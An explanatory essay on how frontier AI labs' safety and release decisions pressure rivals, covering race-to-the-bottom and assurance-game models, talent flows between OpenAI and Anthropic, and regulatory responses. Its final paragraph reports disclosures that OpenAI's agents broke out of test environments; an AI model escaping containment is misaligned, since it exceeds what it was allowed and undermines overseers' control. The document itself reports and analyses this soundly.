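# How one AI lab's safety and release decisions put pressure on its rivals

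## How one lab's decision changes the choices of its rivals

Frontier labs are companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of ability reached so far. They compete for the same customers and researchers and much of the same capital, and they watch one another closely. When one releases a model, holds one back, adopts a safety rule or drops one, its competitors often change their own plans soon afterwards. Sometimes they are reacting to the first lab, but at other times all the labs are reacting to a new law, a newly discovered danger or a technique that has just become available to everyone. In those cases, the order of their announcements is little evidence that one lab influenced another.

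### The labs and their decisions

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit research group and released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. People who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. One of them, Dario Amodei, is now its chief executive. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, traces a race-like dynamic towards ever more powerful models to the split between the two companies. Google DeepMind, Google's AI arm, makes the Gemini models. Elon Musk started xAI, now SpaceXAI, in 2023. Meta, which owns Facebook, and DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that grew out of a hedge fund, have published the weights of many of their models. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and the right hardware can run it.

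Competition affects the six labs differently. Google and Meta can fund AI from advertising income, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend on AI sales and on investors who expect those sales to grow.

A lab's release decisions and safety decisions can both affect its rivals. A release decision determines when a model leaves the lab and whether the lab offers it to everyone, limits it to a few selected customers, or publishes the weights for download. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports Amodei's statement that Anthropic held back its model Mythos for four months. A safety decision determines how a lab trains, tests and guards its models and what it tells outsiders about them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, describes a safety decision that involved no release. The two kinds overlap, since a lab that shortens its safety tests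 can usually release sooner.

The first mover is the lab that makes a given decision before its rivals. A rival follows when it makes a similar decision that it would have made later, or not at all, if the first mover had not acted. Particular cases are hard to judge mostly because nobody can observe what the rival would have done otherwise.

### How a decision reaches a rival

One lab's decisions affect its rivals most obviously through customers. If a lab releases a better model, buyers can switch to it, and its rivals lose sales until they have something comparable. In principle, customers can reward safety in the same way. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three worked at OpenAI, start from the standard economics of product safety, in which buyers who care about safety and can judge it will pay less for a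 dangerous product or refuse it. They doubt that this works well for AI, because buyers can't inspect a complex model for safety, just as they can't inspect aviation software. If they are right, customers respond much faster to a more capable model than to a safer one. A business that suffers a leak or an embarrassing failure also learns something about safety, but only after the harm has occurred.

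Researchers can put pressure on labs because they know from the inside what a lab tests and what it skips, they are scarce, and a rival will usually hire them. Askell and colleagues pointed out that employees of technology companies had already shown that they cared about the social effects of what they were building. Amodei claims that this pressure is strong, and that rivals take an interest in a practice once a few recruits have told them it was why they chose Anthropic. The pressure can also work against caution. Many researchers want to work where the strongest models and the most computing power are, and a lab that holds back for long may lose them to one that does not.

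Investors pay for computing power years before it earns anything, so they care about who will be ahead later. A rival's successful release makes them ask why their own company has nothing to match it. The usual case for hurrying, as Askell and colleagues describe it, is that the first company gains customers who find it hard to switch and gets early access to hardware, data and research talent. They also note that a latecomer can build on the front-runner's research and enter a market whose demand and regulation are already clearer, and that some studies find late movers often do better. So a company does not always have to answer a rival's release, although its investors may believe that it does.

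Once one lab has adopted a safeguard, journalists and officials can ask its rivals why they have not, and a legislator who wants to require it can point to a company that already has it in place. The first lab may welcome such a law, since it would put the same burden on its rivals. Askell and colleagues give the example of Microsoft, which called for regulation that would require every maker of facial recognition systems to invest in safeguards against misuse. Comparisons between labs can also weaken standards, because the first lab to drop a rule takes most of the criticism and the next can say that it is only doing what others do.

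The last route is demonstration. A working product shows rivals that the thing can be built and roughly how far along its maker is. The classic case is the Soviet launch of the satellite Sputnik in October 1957. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, recount that President Eisenhower did not treat speed as a priority for the American satellite programme until Sputnik, and that an American satellite was in orbit within four months of the launch. They contrast this with South Africa's nuclear weapons programme, which stayed secret and set off no comparable race. Safety practices can also spread by demonstration. When a lab publishes a method for making models harder to misuse, its rivals don't have to invent one. If it lets outsiders in and stays in business, it shows that a company can do so and survive.

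Each of these routes can push labs towards more caution or less. In a race to the bottom, each lab cuts safety work because its rivals might. In what Amodei calls a race to the top, labs match each other's safety practices to win staff, customers and a good reputation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) concedes that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom, which he calls "very real", and presents the race to the top as a way to counteract it. People disagree about whether his own company's presence at the frontier helps on balance. Theory doesn't show which force is stronger, but it does show fairly precisely what each depends on.

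### A model of the race to the bottom

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagined several teams competing to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. A team's capability, *c*, represents its skill and resources and ranges from 0 to a maximum, µ. Each team then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.

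After that, only the winner's precautions affect the outcome. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s*; otherwise there is a disaster that hits everybody. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* measures what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

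In an example with two teams that know each other's capabilities, team A has a capability of 1.2, team B has 1.0, and enmity is 1. If both take complete precautions, A scores 0.2 and B scores 0, so A wins without a disaster. B gets nothing from that outcome, but it can overtake A by lowering its safety level to just under 0.8, which gives it nearly an 80 per cent chance of success. A then lowers its own safety level slightly to regain the lead, and the two keep making cuts until B has no precautions left and scores 1.0. A can match that score with a safety level of 0.2, so it stops there. A still wins, but with an 80 per cent chance of disaster.

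In general, the winner's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A lead of 0.5 instead of 0.2 would reduce the chance of disaster to 50 per cent. Halving enmity with the lead still at 0.2 reduces it to 60 per cent, because B gives up sooner. Once A's safety level has fallen to 0.4, B could win only by going below 0.2. B now values A's success half as much as its own, so a 20 per cent chance of succeeding itself is worth no more to B than a 40 per cent chance that A succeeds.

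Those figures are for one particular pair of teams. Armstrong and colleagues also derived the average risk over all the capabilities that teams might turn out to have. With capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, and enmity at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability only | 33% | 67% |
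| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams make things worse for a slightly different reason in each row. A team that knows nothing weighs how much a small cut in safety improves its chance of winning against how much the cut hurts if it wins anyway. The improvement is the same however many rivals there are, but the expected harm shrinks as rivals are added, because a team with four rivals will usually lose and then its own lack of precautions doesn't hurt it. When every team knows everything, the risk depends on the gap between the best two teams, which narrows as more teams join. On these numbers, the average gap is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five.

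As an exception, extra teams lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters far more than corner-cutting. If the maximum capability is 10 instead of 2, the chance of disaster falls from about 1.3 per cent with two teams to 0.5 per cent with five. Only weak teams cut corners in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

Surprisingly, the teams in this example can take fewer precautions when they know more. Two teams that know neither their own capability nor their rival's take full precautions. If each team knows only its own capability, a weak team will realise that it has little chance of winning safely, and one with a capability of 0.5 picks a safety level of only 0.25. If both teams know both capabilities, even two strong teams will undercut each other on safety when their capabilities are close. Real labs give their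 rivals this kind of information with every release and every published test score.

The model makes two assumptions that may not hold for companies. First, safety only hurts a lab's chance of winning. No customer pays extra for it and no researcher changes jobs over it, so Armstrong and colleagues' scoring rule excludes a race to the top. Second, the race has a single finish line. Askell and colleagues think AI may be a perpetual race in which labs keep trying to stay ahead, but they still expect a weaker incentive to cut back on safety when the gap between labs is small and being first is valuable.

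Emery-Xu and colleagues changed one assumption, and with it the conclusion about knowledge. In the 2013 model the highest score wins for certain. They let luck in, by means of a number they call decisiveness, *m*. If two rivals have net performance (capability minus safety) of *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

e^(*m k*₁) / (e^(*m k*₁) + e^(*m k*₂)),

where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and not enmity. A lead of 0.2 then gives a 55 per cent chance of winning when *m* is 1, 77 per cent when *m* is 6, and near certainty when *m* is 50. The older model is the extreme case in which *m* is infinite.

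When a small lead does little to determine who wins, close rivals have less reason to cut corners on safety. Rivals who learn that they are far apart also feel less pressure to do so. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore found that making capabilities public is safer than leaving each side to know only its own, except in highly decisive races. In the example they plot, this reverses at an *m* of about 6. Their history of the missile race shows how secrecy can intensify competition. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of intercontinental missiles, and the United States built quickly because it believed it was behind. By 1961, the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4.

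Emery-Xu and colleagues wrote about states and weapons, so their result applies to companies only by analogy, but it shows that the disagreement about openness depends on how decisive the race is. The lead among frontier labs has changed hands several times, which suggests that the race is not very decisive and that openness about progress should calm people. Someone who expects the first lab to automate AI research to stay ahead for good believes the race is much more decisive, and on that view the 2013 warning about knowing rivals' progress still applies.

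The conclusion about the number of competitors has held up better. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental work. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more firms raises both the overall speed and the risk of catastrophe. In a large enough market, firms race even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative for them.

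There is a little evidence on whether people behave like this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) matched volunteers in pairs and had them choose in each round between safe and unsafe development. Safe development moved a player one step, while unsafe development moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised the risk that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. The researchers had preregistered a prediction that a higher maximum would make people more careful, but it failed because players facing 60 and 90 per cent behaved alike. Their prediction about individual taste for risk also failed.

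The opponent's previous move did predict an unsafe choice. In the fullest version of the analysis, which covered choices by 338 people, an unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8. A safe move by the opponent also made a switch to safe play more likely. Players who were behind tended to take more risks, but that estimate was less stable and was statistically significant in only one of two versions. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after the planned tests had found nothing, so the patterns are leads for another experiment more than settled findings. The players also risked only a setback to themselves, never a shared disaster.

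### When caution can spread

Rivals' matching of both caution and racing is hard to reconcile with the prisoner's dilemma, the most common description of AI competition. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. If that description were right, a cautious first mover could never change a rival's choice and would only fall behind.

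An assurance game, which game theorists also call a stag hunt, differs in one respect. Each side prefers caution if the other is cautious, and prefers racing only if the other races. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, shows that the same contest can be either game, depending on how dangerous the technology is. Suppose that winning the race safely is worth 10 to a lab, that losing to a rival who succeeds is worth −10, that a disaster is worth −90 to everyone, and that nothing changes if nobody races. If both race, each has an even chance of getting there first. Lab A's average payoffs are then:

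| Lab A | Lab B | A's payoff if the winner has a 5% chance of disaster | A's payoff if the chance is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 0 | 0 |
| Races | Holds back | 5 | −10 |
| Races | Races | −4.5 | −18 |
| Holds back | Races | −14 | −26 |

At a 5 per cent risk, A does better by racing whether B holds back (5 against 0) or races (−4.5 against −14), which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. At 20 per cent, A still does better by racing if B races (−18 against −26), but does better by holding back if B holds back (0 against −10). The game changes at the level of risk where racing alone stops being worthwhile. This threshold is *W* / (*W* + *D*), where *W* is the value of winning and *D* is the size of the loss in a disaster, or 10 per cent on these numbers. It does not depend on how bad it would be to lose to the rival, even though fear of losing is the reason people most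 often give for racing.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) take a similar view of competition between states to build superintelligence, which they call a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. They argue that the assumptions that might persuade the United States to race also imply that racing would increase the risks of great-power war and of losing control of the technology.

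In an assurance game, both racing and both holding back are stable outcomes, and when both labs are racing, a lab loses if it alone stops. At the 20 per cent risk in the table, A should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 44 per cent chance that B will. If B moves first and visibly holds back at some sacrifice to itself, it can raise A's estimate above that threshold, while a report that B is secretly racing can lower it below. At a 5 per cent risk, no such signal would change A's choice, because A prefers racing whatever it expects B to do. But evidence that the danger is greater than A had thought could change how A ranks the outcomes, so a lab that publishes worrying test results may affect its rivals more than one that adopts a rule.

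Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make cooperation between AI companies more likely. Four closely match the table's four rows: a company gains a lot if all are cautious, loses little if it alone is cautious, gains little by racing while others hold back, and suffers badly if everyone races. The fifth is trust, which corresponds to A's estimate of what B will do.

The same table can also represent the race to the top. At a 5 per cent risk, A gains 5 by racing while B holds back. Suppose that by racing alone A also lost researchers, customers and reputation worth more than 5. A would then do better to hold back as long as B did, and the prisoner's dilemma would become an assurance game even though the danger had not changed. Part of that loss depends on B's existence, since dissatisfied researchers need somewhere else to go. Amodei's theory therefore depends on how large the loss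 is in practice.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modeled two firms that care only about profit and found that they can still choose caution. Each firm can change its speed at any moment, while safety research advances at its own steady rate. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a growing risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. The paper concentrates on simple patterns of behavior, in which firms respond to the current state of the race. If the risk is low, racing is the only stable pattern of this kind. If the risk is high, racing is no longer stable, but pacing is, meaning that the firms slow down so that safety work can keep up, without stopping altogether. At intermediate levels of risk, both patterns are stable, as in an assurance game.

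The choice can be close. In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example from the middle zone, a leader whose rival always races scores 0.3448 on their scale by racing from the start. If it slows down until the rival catches up and then races again, it scores 0.3396, or 1.5 per cent less. If the rival would join it in pacing, the same slowdown brings lasting safety and is worth making.

Secrecy matters here for a different reason than in the missile race. Labs have models that outsiders have not seen, so a lab can break an understanding and build a lead before anyone notices. The longer the delay between building a model and releasing it, the harder pacing is to sustain in the middle zone, because the lead already exists by the time a rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that labs could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance through an embedded evaluator, an outside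 safety assessor who works inside a lab with access like an employee's. Armstrong and colleagues had found that knowledge of rivals intensifies the race. The two results are compatible because knowing that a rival is close is dangerous if the only response is to cut corners, but useful if it lets a lab check that the rival is keeping to a slower pace.

### Telling following from coincidence

In all of these models, the analyst can see why each side moved. With real companies, the analyst must infer those reasons from dates, documents and public statements, some of which are self-serving. Five questions help the analyst judge whether a rival followed another lab's lead.

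1. Who moved first? The order of announcements can mislead, because a lab may have settled on a step months before it said anything. Drafts, job advertisements and staff testimony are better guides to when a decision took shape.

2. How long did the rival take? The answer means little without some idea of how long the work requires. A company can rewrite a policy in a fortnight, but training a new model takes months. If a rival releases a model a week after the first mover, it had almost certainly built the model already, and the most that the first mover can have changed is the date.

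3. How alike were the two decisions? Two labs that both promise to test for dangerous abilities may simply have read the same research. If they share an unusual threshold, an exception or a turn of phrase, copying is a better explanation. It also matters whether the rival took on the costly part of the commitment or only its name.

4. What reasons did the rival give? A lab that loosens a rule has a motive to blame its competitors, and a lab that tightens one has a motive to present the idea as its own. An admission that runs against the speaker's interest therefore counts for more, as do internal messages that nobody wrote for publication.

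5. What else could explain the match? A law may have bound both labs, or the same incident alarmed them. The same customer may have asked both for the same thing, or an employee may have carried the idea from one to the other, which is influence of a kind but not competitive pressure. Labs that did not move are useful here. If a third company faced the same law and the same incident and changed nothing, the common cause looks weaker, and so does any claim that the first mover's decision left its rivals no choice.

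## Staff movement and the claim that OpenAI had to follow Anthropic

People often claim that OpenAI would have lost researchers if it had not matched Anthropic's safety practices. This claim combines a prediction, that enough researchers would have left to hurt the company, with an explanation, that OpenAI acted because it feared losing them. Either could be true without the other. OpenAI might have adopted a safeguard for an unrelated reason, such as a new law, even if researchers would have left without it. Or its managers might have acted on an unfounded fear that researchers would leave.

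### Where the claim comes from

Nobody prominent seems to have made this exact claim. The nearest public statement comes from an unnamed OpenAI investor. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported the investor as saying that AI chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep top researchers. That remark covers the whole industry and does not mention Anthropic. The claim about OpenAI is better understood as a strong version of an account that Anthropic's chief executive gives.

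In his November 2026 essay, Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates and that many joined because of some "responsible or positive practice X". He asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason, and says those companies then become more interested in X "almost without fail". He thinks people underestimate this effect because it is implicit and decentralised, and says it still works, though less powerfully, for a lab that is not in the lead.

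Amodei's account does not establish that OpenAI had to follow Anthropic. A company can be interested in a practice without adopting it, and Amodei names no company, practice or date that anyone could check. His account is also about candidates who declined a job, while the claim is about staff who would have quit. He knows more about Anthropic's recruiting than almost anyone, but he is also praising his own company. He asks candidates to pass on their reason for declining, and a recruiter who learns this will give the reason less weight, although the candidates did still turn the job down.

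Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, calls the dynamic "cool" and thinks its effects are usually good, but he raises a different doubt in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). Anthropic selects for cultural fit, so a candidate who wants the job has a reason to cite X whether or not X mattered to them. The company the candidate turned down then gets a false impression of how much X matters to recruiting.

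If he is right, that weakens the prediction about staff more than the explanation of the company's behaviour. A rival that adopts a practice because it wrongly believes researchers care about it has still followed Anthropic, in the sense that it would not have acted without Anthropic. But the change is probably fragile, because a company that adopts a practice to please recruits, and then sees no change in who accepts its offers, has little reason to keep the expensive parts.

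Another Anthropic employee, Holden Karnofsky, has described how competition for staff puts pressure on both Anthropic and its rivals. Fortune (2025) reported that he works on the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its written rules for testing and safeguarding models. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, he says recruiting is one way a safety-minded frontier lab can improve its competitors, because if responsible companies hire more easily, the others have to improve. But he also says that if Anthropic slowed down, its rivals would be delighted, partly because people who "want to be on the frontier and want to win" would go to them instead. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and has a large financial stake in the company.

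His two remarks are consistent if researchers respond differently to different practices. Far more of them may want to work at a lab that tests its models thoroughly than at one that has fallen behind. Whether a rival must match a practice to keep its staff therefore depends a good deal on the practice.

### When matching pays

The condition can be written as an inequality. Let *a* be the number of researchers who would leave a lab if it did not adopt a practice but would stay if it did. Let *b* be the number who would leave because the lab adopted it, for instance because it slowed their work. *R* is the cost of replacing one researcher, including the work lost in the meantime, and *C* is the cost of the practice, including any revenue lost to delay. On staffing grounds alone, the lab gains by matching its rival when

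(*a* − *b*) × *R* > *C*.

The numbers below are invented, including the $20 million used for *R*. A system card is the report a lab publishes when it releases a model, describing the model's abilities, risks and safety tests.

| Practice | Leave without it (*a*) | Leave because of it (*b*) | Replacement costs avoided | Cost of the practice (*C*) | Worth matching? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fuller system card | 5 | 0 | $100 million | $5 million | Yes |
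| An embedded evaluator | 20 | 2 | $360 million | $60 million | Yes |
| A two-month delay to a release | 30 | 15 | $300 million | $1,000 million | No |

More people care about the delay than about any other practice in the table, but it is the only one the lab would not match. It would take a net loss of more than 50 researchers to make the lab match it. So if talent pressure works at all, it should easily spread safeguards that are easy to adopt, but hardly ever lead a lab to accept major sacrifices such as the delay.

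The figure for *R* is not wildly unrealistic. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI had offered some staff retention bonuses of more than $2 million, plus $20 million or more in extra equity, to stop them joining Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded. A company that offers that much to keep someone presumably expects to lose at least as much if they leave. For the most sought-after people, *R* may be far higher. At $100 million each, the 15 researchers in the last row would be worth $1.5 billion, and the lab would accept the delay.

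As those counter-offers suggest, a lab can also keep its staff with money instead of safeguards, which the inequality leaves out. Bonuses of $2 million each for the 20 people who want an embedded evaluator would cost $40 million, less than the evaluator. But the lab would have to know who they are. If it had to pay 100 people to be sure of reaching those 20, the bonuses would cost $200 million, and the evaluator would be cheaper.

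Managers also have to guess at *a*. They hear from people who resign, candidates who decline offers and staff who complain, and each group has reasons to overstate or understate what it would do. Actual departures are the best available check on those guesses.

### Departures from OpenAI, 2020 to 2024

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in late 2020 over a concern that it was putting commercial products ahead of safety, according to *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* (Lazzaro, 2024). A Wall Street Journal account carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima adds other reasons, including rivalry over power and credit and "personal wounds that have never healed". The group included people who had led OpenAI's policy work, its research on the inner workings of models and the engineering of GPT-3, then its largest language model. Paul Christiano, who had led the team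 working on alignment (making AI systems pursue what their developers intend), left at about the same time but set up his own research centre.

Anthropic did not exist in 2020, so these departures cannot be a case of OpenAI following it. They matter because they created the alternative employer that the talent claim depends on. From 2021, a researcher unhappy with safety at OpenAI could do similar work for another company in the same city.

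The clearest example of staff forcing a decision came in November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Within days, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. Altman came back, and three directors who had focused on AGI safety lost their seats (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*).

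In the inequality, *a* was almost the whole company, which no board could have replaced. The threat to leave was believable because Microsoft had said it would hire everyone. But the staff were defending their chief executive against the directors most closely associated with caution, and many stood to gain from a planned sale of employee shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The episode shows that staff have leverage when they act together, but not whether they would use it to demand more safety. A few dozen safety researchers acting separately have far less power.

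The 2024 departures from OpenAI are the closest thing to a test of this claim. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who resigned that April, told Goldman that about 30 people at OpenAI had worked on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained by August. Jan Leike and Sutskever resigned in May. They had jointly led the "superalignment" team, which looked for ways to control AI far more capable than people. Leike wrote on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Kokotajlo described the exits as uncoordinated, with people "individually giving up", and said he could not speak for all of their reasons.

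Leike's case fits Amodei's account better than any other. He moved to Anthropic within the month, and Lazzaro observed that his new job sounded almost identical to his old one, so he is unlikely to have moved for a change of work. She concluded that a lab's commitment to safety might become an increasingly important factor in hiring. Her article also reports the more practical grievance that OpenAI never gave the superalignment team the resources it had promised. A safety researcher would find it hard to separate a lab's attitude to safety from how it allocates computing power.

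John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, also joined Anthropic that summer, so a count of moves would include him alongside Leike. But he wrote at the time that he was not leaving because alignment research lacked support, and that OpenAI's leaders had been committed to it. He stayed at Anthropic for about six months before moving to a start-up. Sutskever founded his own company, and Kokotajlo did not join a competitor.

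OpenAI's response does not look much like matching Anthropic. It dissolved the superalignment team and let some of the remaining members continue similar work elsewhere in the company. It set up a safety and security committee and appointed Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, to its board. The committee and the appointment may well have been a response to the criticism, but neither copied a particular Anthropic practice. In the same months, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most powerful models. Goldman reports that this disappointed Kokotajlo but did not surprise him.

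In 2024, the claim was fairly accurate about departures but did badly at explaining OpenAI's conduct. Some researchers did leave over safety, but OpenAI accepted the loss and went on releasing models. One plausible reason is that it did not need most of them to build its next product. By comparison, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, took 20 of its staff to her start-up, Thinking Machines Lab, before she had announced it, according to Reuters reporting cited by Nolan. That is more than the 14 or so safety researchers Kokotajlo counted, and Murati was not recruiting on a promise of greater caution.

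### What the 2025 figures measure

The statistics that people quote most often in support of the talent claim come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers across the technology industry. In its 2025 report, engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. Between Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour. SignalFire also compared how well companies kept the people they had hired:

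| Company | Still there after two years |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% |
| OpenAI | 67% |
| Meta | 64% |

A ratio doesn't show how many people moved. Eight engineers moving one way and one moving back gives the same ratio as 800 and 100, but in the smaller case a single extra return would cut it to 4 to 1. The relative size of the companies matters too. If OpenAI had 3,000 staff, Anthropic had 1,000, and 1 per cent of each moved to the other, thirty people would go one way and ten the other. The ratio would be 3 to 1 even though staff at both companies were equally likely to move. SignalFire's phrase "more likely" could mean that it had already adjusted for size, or it could be a loose description of head counts. Anthropic was also growing fast, and a company with many vacancies hires more people from everywhere.

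Nolan describes the retention figures as covering employees hired over the previous two years. According to SignalFire's own wording, which the web page *#2 AI Labs* reproduces, they cover people hired at least two years earlier. Of those Anthropic hired, 80 per cent were still there at the end of their second year. Anyone who left later counts as retained. Leike, for example, counts as retained by OpenAI because he joined in 2021 and did not resign until 2024.

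Google DeepMind's case shows why staff retention and the exchange of staff between labs should be considered separately. DeepMind kept its staff almost as well as Anthropic did, yet it had the most lopsided exchange with Anthropic. This may be partly because DeepMind reportedly holds some researchers to noncompete clauses of six to twelve months, during which it pays them not to work for a rival. These clauses discourage people from leaving without making them any happier with the company's safety work.

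SignalFire explained Anthropic's position mainly by factors other than safety. Employees told SignalFire that Anthropic welcomed intellectual debate and gave researchers autonomy, and SignalFire also pointed to flexible working and clear career paths. Nolan adds that Claude is popular with software developers, who might want to work on a tool they already use. She also cites Anthropic's commitment to safety, with Leike as her example. Career records cannot establish which of these reasons decided a person's move.

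### Moves in both directions in 2026

By 2026 safety specialists were no longer moving so clearly in one direction, towards Anthropic. In February OpenAI hired its head of preparedness, the executive responsible for preparing for severe risks from its models, from Anthropic. The job was advertised with a base salary of up to $555,000, according to Tang, in *OpenAI fills safety job listed at US$555,000 with Anthropic hire*. The hire shows how practices can spread between labs without any threat of resignation, because a new head of safety brings knowledge of how the previous employer did things.

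In June, two of Google's best-known researchers left in the same week. Noam Shazeer, who co-led work on Gemini, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, went to Anthropic (Southern, 2026, *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*). Since both left the same employer, with the same safety practices, dissatisfaction with safety at Google could not by itself explain why they chose different rivals.

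Anthropic gained several other prominent people that year. Haranas (2026), in *Anthropic's 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026*, lists co-founders of OpenAI and xAI and the president of Microsoft's AI platform. The OpenAI co-founder, Andrej Karpathy, had left OpenAI in 2024, so it did not lose an employee when Anthropic hired him. The site TensorFeed still treated his arrival as a victory over OpenAI.

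Clive Chan, the second person hired into OpenAI's hardware team, did move directly to Anthropic, in June. 智东西's *突发！OpenAI芯片元老加入Anthropic* (2026), a Chinese technology report, gives his public explanation. He praised the talent, values and ambition of Anthropic's team, and said he could not shake the urge to climb a new mountain from the bottom. He also called OpenAI's chip team the best in the world. "Values" could include safety, but it is one word in a statement mostly about the appeal of building something new.

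OpenAI also gained staff. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, was reportedly returning to OpenAI to work on AI that helps improve its successors. Cat Wu, who had led product for Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, joined OpenAI in November. She was one of three senior people who left the Claude Code team within two weeks, according to TMTPost's *Cat Wu入职OpenAI，Anthropic上市前突现核心离职潮*.

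Staff at Anthropic, as well as OpenAI, have complained about safety. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in 2026 and publicly attacked the company's safety practices, and Curi reports that several colleagues who stayed endorsed his concerns. If staff pressure pushes OpenAI towards Anthropic's standards, it should also push Anthropic to raise those standards.

### Pay, shares and the work itself

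Money is the most obvious alternative explanation for this movement. Competition for researchers drove the largest pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. In June of that year, Altman said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A safety practice would have to matter a great deal to researchers to outweigh such sums, at least if they had not already ruled a company out.

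Yet neither high pay nor a commitment to safety reliably kept people. Meta paid the most, but Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that several of its expensive recruits soon left, some of them for OpenAI. Safe Superintelligence, the lab most explicitly devoted to safety, lost its chief executive to Meta.

The value of shares also depends on when someone joins. Newer labs struggle to match the cash that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic pay, and recruits may see the newer labs' stock options as riskier, according to Fortune (2026). An established lab approaching a stock market listing can offer both a high salary and the prospect of a large gain. By July 2026 Anthropic was preparing to list at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. Axios cites a source who said Amodei was worried about new people coming for the money instead of the mission.

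That worry affects his recruiting argument. Someone who left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2021 was joining a small company with no product and probably giving up some security. By 2026 the same move could be the most lucrative one available. Anthropic's later hires are therefore weaker evidence of what researchers think of its safety practices than its early ones were, even if every new recruit mentions those practices in the interview.

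Researchers also told Axios that they cared about access to computing power, influence over what a company builds and the freedom to pursue their own technical approach. These concerns overlap with safety, since a person who wants to study how models deceive users needs computing power and a manager who will approve the project. Leike's complaint about OpenAI was partly that his team lacked computing power. A rival could respond to such a complaint by giving its safety team more machines, without copying any of Anthropic's rules.

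These three explanations predict different patterns of staff movement. If pay drives it, flows should follow compensation and share prices. If product success drives it, they should follow the release of strong models. If safety drives it, they should shift after a lab adopts or drops a safeguard, most of all among staff who know what the safeguard does. The published figures are too coarse to separate the three. SignalFire's figures cover engineers as a group over a long period in which Anthropic's reputation for safety, the success of its products and its valuation all rose.

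### Pressure from people who stay

Employees can influence a company without resigning, because the possibility that they might leave gives weight to what they say inside it. There is stronger evidence that this kind of influence affected OpenAI's behaviour. Greg Brockman, its president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, very late, an independent auditing bill in California. Researchers and other employees told Curi they had helped move the company away from resisting regulation.

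OpenAI gave a different reason. A spokesperson said that the company valued internal debate but that "what we're seeing in our own technology" drove its positions. People close to the labs also told Curi that executives were adapting to a political backlash and to safety incidents, and that once some regulation seemed inevitable, they preferred to shape it. Other reports from September 2026 also give several causes. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* says OpenAI was rethinking its safety strategies in response to fears among "employees and others". *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) says the company's more cautious turn followed resignations, warnings from former researchers and disclosures that its agents had broken out of test environments.

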